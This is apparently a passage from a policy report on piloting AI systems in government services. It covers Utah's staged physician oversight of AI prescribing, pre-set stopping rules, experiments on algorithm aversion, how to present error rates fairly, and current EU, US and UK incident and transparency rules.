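### The UK's Department for Work and Pensions: dropped quietly

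The Guardian reported in January 2025, using freedom of information requests, that Britain's welfare department had dropped at least six AI prototypes. They included A-cubed, which was meant to help staff steer jobseekers into work, and Aigent, which was meant to speed up disability payments. Officials had written internally of "frustrations and false starts" and of how difficult it was to make AI systems reliable, scalable and thoroughly tested.

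No publicised failure seems to have prompted these decisions. The officials' comments suggest technical problems, which fits what practitioners told Chappidi and Singh about their own abandoned projects. But without published test results, nobody outside the department can tell how much poor performance mattered compared with cost. The government also changed in July 2024, so new priorities may have contributed. Pilots are meant to let agencies drop weak prototypes early, but when an agency does so quietly, others cannot learn what went wrong.

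### Utah: oversight that loosens in stages

A pilot can also limit the harm from early mistakes while officials collect data. In October 2026 Utah approved a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health writes new prescriptions for acne from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

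Utah had already begun a similar pilot with another company, Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians review renewals for the first 250 patients in real time and for the next 1,000 afterwards. Even if physicians found no errors, each stage could provide little evidence about rare ones, as the table shows.

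| Pilot and stage | Patients reviewed by the end of the stage | Highest error rate still plausible after no errors |
|---|---|---|
| Acne, approval before prescribing | 100 | 3% |
| Acne, review afterwards | 500 | 0.6% |
| Renewals, review in real time | 250 | 1.2% |
| Renewals, review afterwards | 1,250 | 0.24% |

The main advantage of the first stage is that physicians can stop a wrong prescription before the patient receives it, so the state can count errors without waiting for them to harm someone. This works only if physicians actually check the prescriptions. Spanish police officers accepted VioGén's ratings about 95% of the time, and a busy physician may likewise approve whatever the system proposes.

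Weekly samples usually catch common faults but often miss rare ones. If a physician checked 20 of 400 prescriptions each week, a fault that affected a tenth of them would have an 88% chance of appearing in the first week's sample. A single dangerous prescription would have only a 5% chance of being sampled, so the patient or a journalist might well discover it first.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists its objectives as observing and learning, protecting the public and fostering innovation. The office describes its agreements as a way to gather data over 12 months, not as an endorsement of any product. It may have to stop a pilot to protect the public, even though fostering innovation gives it a reason to continue.

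In April 2026 Utah's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the renewal pilot (Cabrera, 2026, *Medical Licensing Board calls for suspension of Utah pilot program*). Eleven of the 14 board members signed the letter, and the state replied the next day in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) backed the board in May. Utah nevertheless approved the acne pilot less than six months after the board's letter.

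### Stopping rules fixed in advance

A count of patients can determine when to loosen oversight, but officials also need rules for when to tighten it or stop the pilot. Medical researchers often set such rules before a trial begins. A public body could do the same by writing down which errors count, how it will measure them, and how many would lead it to pause the system.

For example, an agency might decide that serious errors in 1% of cases are acceptable and errors in 3% are not. It could then agree to pause the pilot if an eleventh serious error occurs in the first 500 cases. This rule would needlessly pause the pilot about 1% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and would pause it about 88% of the time if the rate were 3%.

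Suppose a newspaper reports the third serious error after 200 cases. At a rate of 1%, the agency would have expected two by then. Under the rule, it would help the person harmed, check similar cases for a shared error, and continue if it found none. Officials could show that they had chosen the limit before they knew who would be harmed or how the press would react. Without a rule, they would have to choose a standard during the controversy and could pick one that suited what they already wanted to do.

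The rule would also pause the system after an eleventh error even if no newspaper had mentioned the first ten. This may be its greater benefit, since Australia's debt-recovery scheme and the Dutch benefits system continued for years after officials had evidence of serious faults.

Such a rule needs to specify how to calculate each measure and what result is acceptable. Amsterdam had decided to judge its model on bias and on whether it detected problems better than caseworkers, but it had apparently not decided how much bias was too much, or whether the caseworkers' own bias was the benchmark. The project team and Groot Wassink could therefore draw different conclusions from the same results. In New York, a rule requiring 95% accuracy would not have settled anything until the technology office and the auditors agreed on the denominator for calculating accuracy.

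A stopping rule does not bind officials who never agreed to it. Mamdani had no reason to follow a limit that Adams might have set, and New Zealand's minister would probably have stopped the child-welfare study regardless of what its designers had promised to measure. Putting the rule in a contract or regulation would make it harder to ignore, but a new government can usually change those too.

#### The objection that thresholds excuse serious harm

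A pilot's limit of ten errors can start to look like permission to make ten. An agency might tell a family that lost its home that the pilot stayed within its limits, though the family never agreed to them. Officials who want to keep the system can set the limit high or define a serious error narrowly. A simple count also gives a month's delay in payment the same weight as an eviction.

An agency designing a pilot should use the number of errors to decide what happens to the system, but not to decide whether a person harmed by an error gets a remedy. It can set stricter limits for worse harms and have someone outside the project classify the errors. It can also list events that would pause the system the first time they happen, such as a leak of private files or an error likely to recur in every similar case.

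The objection is harder to answer where the worst harm is rare and unavoidable. A child could die during any of the ten child-welfare pilots that the US government funded in August 2026. A rule that ended a pilot after any death would end even tools that protect children better than staff, who also miss children at risk. A rule that allowed a certain number of deaths would be very hard to defend in public, and the pilots are probably too small to show whether the number of deaths was high or low. An agency could instead pause its tool after any death in which a low score had led staff to do less than they otherwise would have. Investigators would have to establish what staff would have done without the score, which is easier if staff record their own judgment before seeing it.

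## Tests of ways to present safety evidence

An agency can use a stopping rule to decide when to pause a system, but most citizens will hear about the failure and not the rule. The agency then has to explain one error to people who know nothing about the system's other cases. Researchers have tested several ways to change how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. Most tests used forecasting tasks or short invented stories, and many measured only whether people became more willing to use the algorithm, not whether they judged it correctly.

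### Describing the algorithm as the usual method

In *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) suspected that people judge algorithms harshly partly because algorithms are the newer option, and examined this in two studies with 1,199 Americans. In the first, a college tested either an admissions officer or an algorithm on 100 old applications, 30 of them from students who had failed to graduate. The officer or algorithm missed 16 of the 30. In the second, a sound analyst or an algorithm missed 12 of 30 faulty loudspeakers.

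Some participants first read that people were the usual method: a person had done the job for ten years, 85% of the field relied on people, and the organisation depended on them. The others read the same things about an algorithm. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 6, how serious the mistakes were and how much continued use of the method worried them. They also recommended either people or algorithms for the future. The table gives the average of the two ratings and the share of participants who still recommended whichever had made the mistakes.

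| Task and usual method | Rating, person erred | Rating, algorithm erred | Gap | Still recommended the person | Still recommended the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, people | 4.23 | 5.01 | 0.78 | 55% | 11% |
| Admissions, algorithm | 4.60 | 4.91 | 0.31 | 18% | 19% |
| Loudspeakers, people | 4.68 | 5.36 | 0.69 | 48% | 6% |
| Loudspeakers, algorithm | 4.93 | 5.16 | 0.23 | 7% | 31% |

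The gap between ratings of the algorithm and the person shrank by more than half in both studies, but mostly because participants judged people more harshly. In the admissions study, harshness towards the algorithm fell by only 0.10 points, which could easily be due to chance, while harshness towards the person rose by 0.37. An agency that wants the public to be more forgiving of its algorithm would gain little from this shift. The effect on recommendations was larger, but most people who had read about the algorithm's mistakes still recommended switching to humans, even when the algorithm was the usual method.

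Participants may have had a good reason to favour the usual method. They knew how often one method had failed but not how often the other had, and ten years of use suggests that a method works reasonably well. Tariq and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They did not preregister the studies, and they described a test with many errors rather than a single incident.

The framing is also honest only for a system that is already the established method, as VioGén was in Spain, so an agency running a pilot could not fairly use it. Even then, long use is weak evidence of quality if nobody has checked the results, as the Dutch childcare-benefit scandal showed.

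### Letting people adjust the result

*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people tolerate an imperfect algorithm better if they can change its answers. Participants predicted how high school students had ranked on a mathematics test and earned more for accurate predictions. They could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average.

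In the first study, with 288 people, 32% chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% of those who could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% of those who could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts. In the second, with 816 people online, 47% chose the model when they couldn't change its forecasts, 68% when they could move each one by up to 2 percentiles, and 71% when they could move each one by up to 10. People who could adjust the forecasts also made smaller errors on average, because more of them used the model.

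A third study tested whether the effect lasts after people see results. Participants made ten forecasts, learned how well they had done, and chose a method for ten more. Those who could adjust the model in the first round were more satisfied, more likely to believe the model forecast better than they did, and more likely to choose it again.

An adjustment of 2 percentiles can barely reduce an average error of 17.5. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. An agency whose caseworkers resist a score might therefore get them to use it more by giving them even limited room to depart from it. But claimants whose payments a system has stopped cannot adjust its decision. A right to correct their records or to appeal might have a similar effect on them, though these experiments did not test one.

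Asking people to help design an algorithm may reduce their aversion to it less than letting them adjust its output. In a later economic experiment, people were again less averse to an algorithm if they could change its output by a few percent, but influence over its input had only a limited effect. Agencies that consult the public usually let people influence the design, not individual results.

### Showing that a system improves

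In the experiments described earlier, people thought humans were better than algorithms at learning from mistakes. An online experiment with 452 participants tested what happens when people see an algorithm improve. Participants estimated how many calls a call centre would receive on a given day, with advice from either an "industry expert" or "prediction software". Some groups first saw the adviser make eight practice estimates. The adviser's error either fell steadily from 12% to 4.5% or fluctuated between about 4.5% and 6.3%.

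Participants who had not seen the software perform gave its advice an average weight of 0.75, where 1 means adopting the advice completely. Those who had watched the version that did not improve gave it 0.40, and those who had watched the version that improved gave it 0.64. The improving version's average error over the eight rounds was slightly larger (6.3%, against 5.5%), so participants were responding to the trend rather than the average error.

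They had some reason to do so, because if the trend continued, the improving software would be off by about 4.5% in the next round, while the other would probably return to about 5.5%. An agency could present the same kind of evidence by publishing error rates before and after each repair. It would have to check that the repair caused the improvement, because error rates also fall when a system receives easier cases. It would mislead people if it implied that a fixed formula was learning.

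### Stating how accurate it is

In *Interaction Context is Key*, Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025) combined 89 effects from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. On average, the remedies reduced aversion by 0.23 standard deviations, so someone who had received one would be less averse than someone who had not about 56% of the time. Remedies that changed the setting in which people encountered the algorithm worked best, reducing aversion by 0.55 standard deviations, which raises that figure to about 65%.

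Capogrosso and colleagues suggest more research on telling people how many others found an algorithm useful, and on describing the task as more objective. Neither approach would show people how often the algorithm is wrong. A government could truthfully announce that thousands of citizens liked its benefits chatbot even if many of them had received wrong answers without realising it.

In *The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information*, Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026) compared advice from human experts, algorithms, and algorithms with human oversight. Participants expected the algorithms with human oversight to be the most accurate but did not follow their advice more. When participants were told how accurate each source was, they used all of the sources more, and used the more accurate ones most, whatever their type.

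The result is encouraging for the use of aggregate performance data, but those participants were deciding whether to take advice, not whether a public body should keep a system that had harmed someone. A stated accuracy can also be wrong for current cases. A model tested on last year's applicants may do worse after the benefit rules change, and the published figure will then falsely reassure people.

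### Choosing a format for the numbers

Research on risk communication, mostly about health, gives more specific advice on presenting figures. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage proposed in 1995 that people reason better with natural frequencies, which are counts that start from one whole group and divide it step by step. An example is "Of 1,000 claims, 30 are fraudulent, and the system flags 21 of those 30." In a 2017 meta-analysis, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs found that about 4% of people solved problems of this kind correctly when given conditional probabilities, and about 24% when given natural frequencies. Because about three quarters of people still got the answer wrong with natural frequencies, an agency should do the final calculation for its readers.

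Figures for staff and for an algorithm should also use the same denominator (the total from which a count comes), because otherwise the one with the larger raw numbers may look worse. In a 1997 study by Kimihiko Yamagishi, people rated a cancer that killed 1,286 of every 10,000 people as riskier than one that killed 24.14 of every 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly.

In experiments published in 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a figure, such as an unemployment estimate, reduced trust only slightly. Vague verbal statements that the figure might be wrong reduced trust more. These results suggest that officials, who may hesitate to publish a range instead of a single figure for fear of seeming unsure, have less to fear than they think.

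### One set of results, described three ways

Suppose a welfare agency tests a system that flags benefit claims for possible fraud. It randomly assigns 10,000 claims to staff and another 10,000 to the system. Reviewers later determine which claims were fraudulent, without knowing whether staff or the system made each flag. The example uses invented figures and assumes, for simplicity, that the two sets of claims have the same make-up.

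| Per 10,000 claims | Staff | System |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims flagged, of 300 | 150 | 210 |
| Honest claimants wrongly flagged, of 9,700 | 485 | 291 |
| Wrongly flagged, of the 970 honest claimants who applied in a minority language | 58 | 97 |
| Wrongly flagged, of the other 8,730 honest claimants | 427 | 194 |

The agency might announce that the system is 96% accurate, since it classified 9,619 of the 10,000 claims correctly. But a system that never flagged anybody would be 97% accurate, because only 3% of claims are fraudulent. Readers could not tell from the accuracy figure whether the system finds any fraud or how many honest people it accuses.

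Alternatively, the agency might say that the system wrongly flags 40% fewer people than staff do. This is more useful because it compares the system with the current process. But readers would not learn that the system still wrongly flags 3 in every 100 honest claimants, or that it wrongly flags 67% more people than staff do among those who apply in a minority language. An opponent could mislead readers just as much by publishing only the 67% figure, even though it is accurate.

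A fuller description might read as follows.

> Of every 1,000 claims, about 30 are fraudulent. Staff flag 15 of these and the system flags 21. Of the 970 honest claims, staff wrongly flag about 49 and the system about 29. The system does worse than staff for honest people who apply in a minority language. It wrongly flags about 10 in every 100 of them (probably between 8 and 12), while staff wrongly flag 6. Among other honest applicants, the system wrongly flags 2 in every 100, while staff wrongly flag 5.

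This takes longer to read, and a newspaper might quote only one sentence of it. It also leaves out what happens to people after a flag, which matters more than the flag itself because the result can be as minor as a phone call asking for a payslip or as serious as losing a month's rent.

Only the description with figures by group suggests an alternative to keeping or cancelling the system. If staff kept handling claims in minority languages and the system handled the rest, there would be 252 wrongful flags per 10,000 claims, fewer than under either method alone. The agency would still need to check how much fraud this arrangement found, and whether the law allows it to treat applicants differently by language.

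Publishing results by group may reduce support for an agency. In an online experiment on predicting loan repayment, participants judged identical risk assessments less fair when told that a statistical model, rather than a human analyst, had made them. Biased errors tended to widen this difference. An agency that discloses a model's 10% error rate for one group may therefore get more criticism than if its staff had made errors at the same rate for that group.

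### What to say after one serious failure

Suppose the system wrongly flags a mother who applied in a minority language. The agency stops her payments, and her landlord evicts the family. The agency could truthfully say that the system wrongly flags only 3% of honest claimants, but that could sound callous, and the relevant figure for people like her is 10%.

The agency should not call the eviction an isolated case either, because it cannot know that yet. If none of the 10,000 claims in the test led to an eviction, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. At that rate, an agency that handles 200,000 claims a year would expect 60 evictions a year.

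On the first day, the agency knows what happened to this family and can say what it is doing for them. It can also stop suspending payments because of flags with the same cause, and say who will check those flags and when the results will be ready. It should give the error rates later, with those results.

Suppose the flag arose because two databases spelled the mother's name differently. In the test, 291 of the system's 501 flags (58%) were wrong, so finding more wrongful flags with that cause would not by itself reveal a shared error. If the agency rechecked 100 flags caused by mismatched names and found about 58 wrong, these flags would be no worse than the system's others. If it found 95 wrong, it would have a shared error to repair and many other families to compensate. The public would need to see the usual error rate alongside the result, since "we found 58 more mistakes" sounds like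 a new scandal without it.

To make a fair comparison with staff, officials would have to search staff decisions in the same way and find out how many families lost their homes after a caseworker wrongly stopped their payments. Otherwise, they would be comparing a failure that a reporter had uncovered with staff failures that nobody had looked for.

No published experiment appears to have tested this sequence of statements. The case for it rests on how much one error can reveal about others, and on findings about what people infer and remember. For example, people forget figures sooner than stories, so the agency might describe how one family got its payments back after the recheck. The same message should include the number of families still waiting.

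### Disclosure before and after a failure

Before anyone is harmed, an agency could publish the kinds of mistakes it expects its AI system to make. If it has said that its chatbot sometimes quotes outdated income limits, a newspaper story about such an answer will reveal little new. Citizens could also check those answers more carefully. However, a detailed list of what a fraud detector misses would help people commit fraud.

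Evidence on how people respond to learning about an AI system's weaknesses in advance is limited. In *To Err Is AI!*, Bharos (2022) tested a debugging exercise in which people looked for faults in an AI system before relying on its advice. The exercise was meant to teach them when to trust the system and when to trust themselves. According to a later published version of the research, participants instead relied on the system less in general, possibly because they had seen its weaknesses so early. A list of failure types might likewise put people off a useful system without helping them to recognise its bad answers. However, reading an agency's warning differs from hunting for faults, so the result may not apply to warnings.

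Independent investigation after a failure is a common recommendation with little experimental support. Outside investigators have less reason to protect the agency, and they can settle disputed facts. The state inspector general's inquiry in Baltimore County did not prevent a lawsuit, but that is a poor measure of its worth. Inquiries can also come too late to inform a decision. Australia's royal commission reported more than three years after the government had stopped relying on averaged income.

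Checking similar cases for a shared error is also only a recommendation, since nobody seems to have tested how it affects public opinion. Its main benefit, finding other people who need help, does not depend on opinion. If a fault affects one in ten similar claims, rechecking 30 of them will find at least one error about 96% of the time. The agency's own staff could do this while an independent inquiry gets started.

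### What governments currently require

In the United States, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, set minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. It required federal agencies to test such systems before deployment, assess their likely effects, monitor them in use, and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to adopt these practices and had to stop using any system that did not comply unless they obtained a waiver. The memorandum did not establish a public record of individual failures, and it did not cover the states, counties, cities and school districts that ran most of the American systems described in earlier sections.

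Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. According to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), the aims include detecting risks early and building public trust. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* lists what counts as serious under the draft guidance, including death, serious damage to health and violations of fundamental rights. A provider could therefore have to report that its system wrongly denied people benefits, even if nobody was physically hurt.

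The duty has had little practical effect so far. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed many of its rules for high-risk systems, partly because European standards bodies had missed their deadlines for writing the technical standards. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates. Rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include decisions on public benefits, apply from 2 December 2027, and rules for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

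*Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* postpones three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems but not the reporting duty in Article 73, which is in another chapter. That duty has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, so the duty will probably not affect most public-sector AI until December 2027.

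The Commission's draft form, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has fields for the dates when the incident happened, when someone detected it and when the manufacturer knew it was reportable. Authorities could use these dates to see how long a fault went unnoticed or unreported, which was the central problem in Australia and the Netherlands. They would also need to know how often agencies use each system, because a system with ten reported incidents in a million decisions may be safer than one with two in 5,000.

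UK government policy requires central departments to publish algorithmic transparency records for tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. Each record describes what the tool does, what data it uses, how people oversee it and what risks the department has identified. The records don't log failures, but they could give journalists and citizens some information about a tool before an incident occurs.

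To put a failure in proportion, the public would need to know how often the system makes such errors, whom they affect, and how often staff make them. None of these rules requires an agency to publish those figures after a failure.

### Helping people judge, or winning their approval

Research on overcoming algorithm aversion usually uses tasks that the algorithm does better than people, so greater willingness to use the algorithm counts as an improvement. But a government system may be worse than the staff it replaces, and a method that makes people accept any algorithm would help keep that system in use. A public body has an interest in such methods because it is defending its own decision to deploy the system.

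To find out whether a presentation helps people judge correctly, researchers need to test it on both a good system and a bad one. In a hypothetical study, half the participants read about a system that makes fewer errors than staff, and half about one that makes more. Each participant then says whether the agency should keep the system they read about. The correct answer is to keep the system if it makes fewer errors than staff and drop it if it makes more.

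| Presentation | Would keep the good system | Would keep the bad system | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story of one failure | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| Story and a reassuring description | 75% | 65% | 55% |
| Story and clear error rates for system and staff | 75% | 30% | 72.5% |

The reassuring description raises average approval from 55% to 70% but does not improve people's judgment. Showing the error rates improves judgment considerably but lowers average approval slightly, to 52.5%. Researchers who measured only approval would recommend the reassuring description.

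By this standard, Cillo and colleagues have the most relevant result, because their participants relied more on sources that were actually more accurate. Tariq and colleagues used a single error rate in each scenario, so they could not test whether describing an algorithm as the usual method would protect a bad algorithm as much as a good one. Being allowed to adjust forecasts by 2 percentiles helped participants only because the model was worth using. With a worse model, it might have cost them money.

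Assurances about human oversight, or about how a system differs from one that failed, carry the same risk. In the survey experiments described earlier, both kinds of assurance lowered participants' expectation of further errors, but participants could not have learned from either whether the second system was any good.

One reply to the objection is that an agency has to describe its system somehow, and calling an algorithm new and experimental influences people just as calling it established does. People who treat a human decision as the natural default may also be showing a bias, and Sunstein and Gaffe discuss status quo bias and herding among the sources of algorithm aversion. If a score protects children, as the Colorado trial suggests, failing to persuade the public could lead to harm. These are good reasons to state true and relevant facts, including how long a system has been in use,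 but they do not justify choosing whichever facts raise approval most.

Some opposition to AI does not rest on a mistake about its accuracy. *Beyond Algorithm Aversion* (Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, 2025) treats the choice between an algorithm and a human as a trade-off between control over a decision and a better outcome. Better statistics cannot show that someone who chooses control is wrong, and treating that preference as a bias to remove assumes that the outcome matters more than control.

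An agency could reduce the temptation to choose flattering figures by deciding on the format before it has any results. It could commit to publishing the same table every quarter, with the same denominators for staff and the AI system and the same breakdown by group, and ask an outside body to check the numbers. After a failure, critics and officials would then start from figures that neither side had chosen in response to it.
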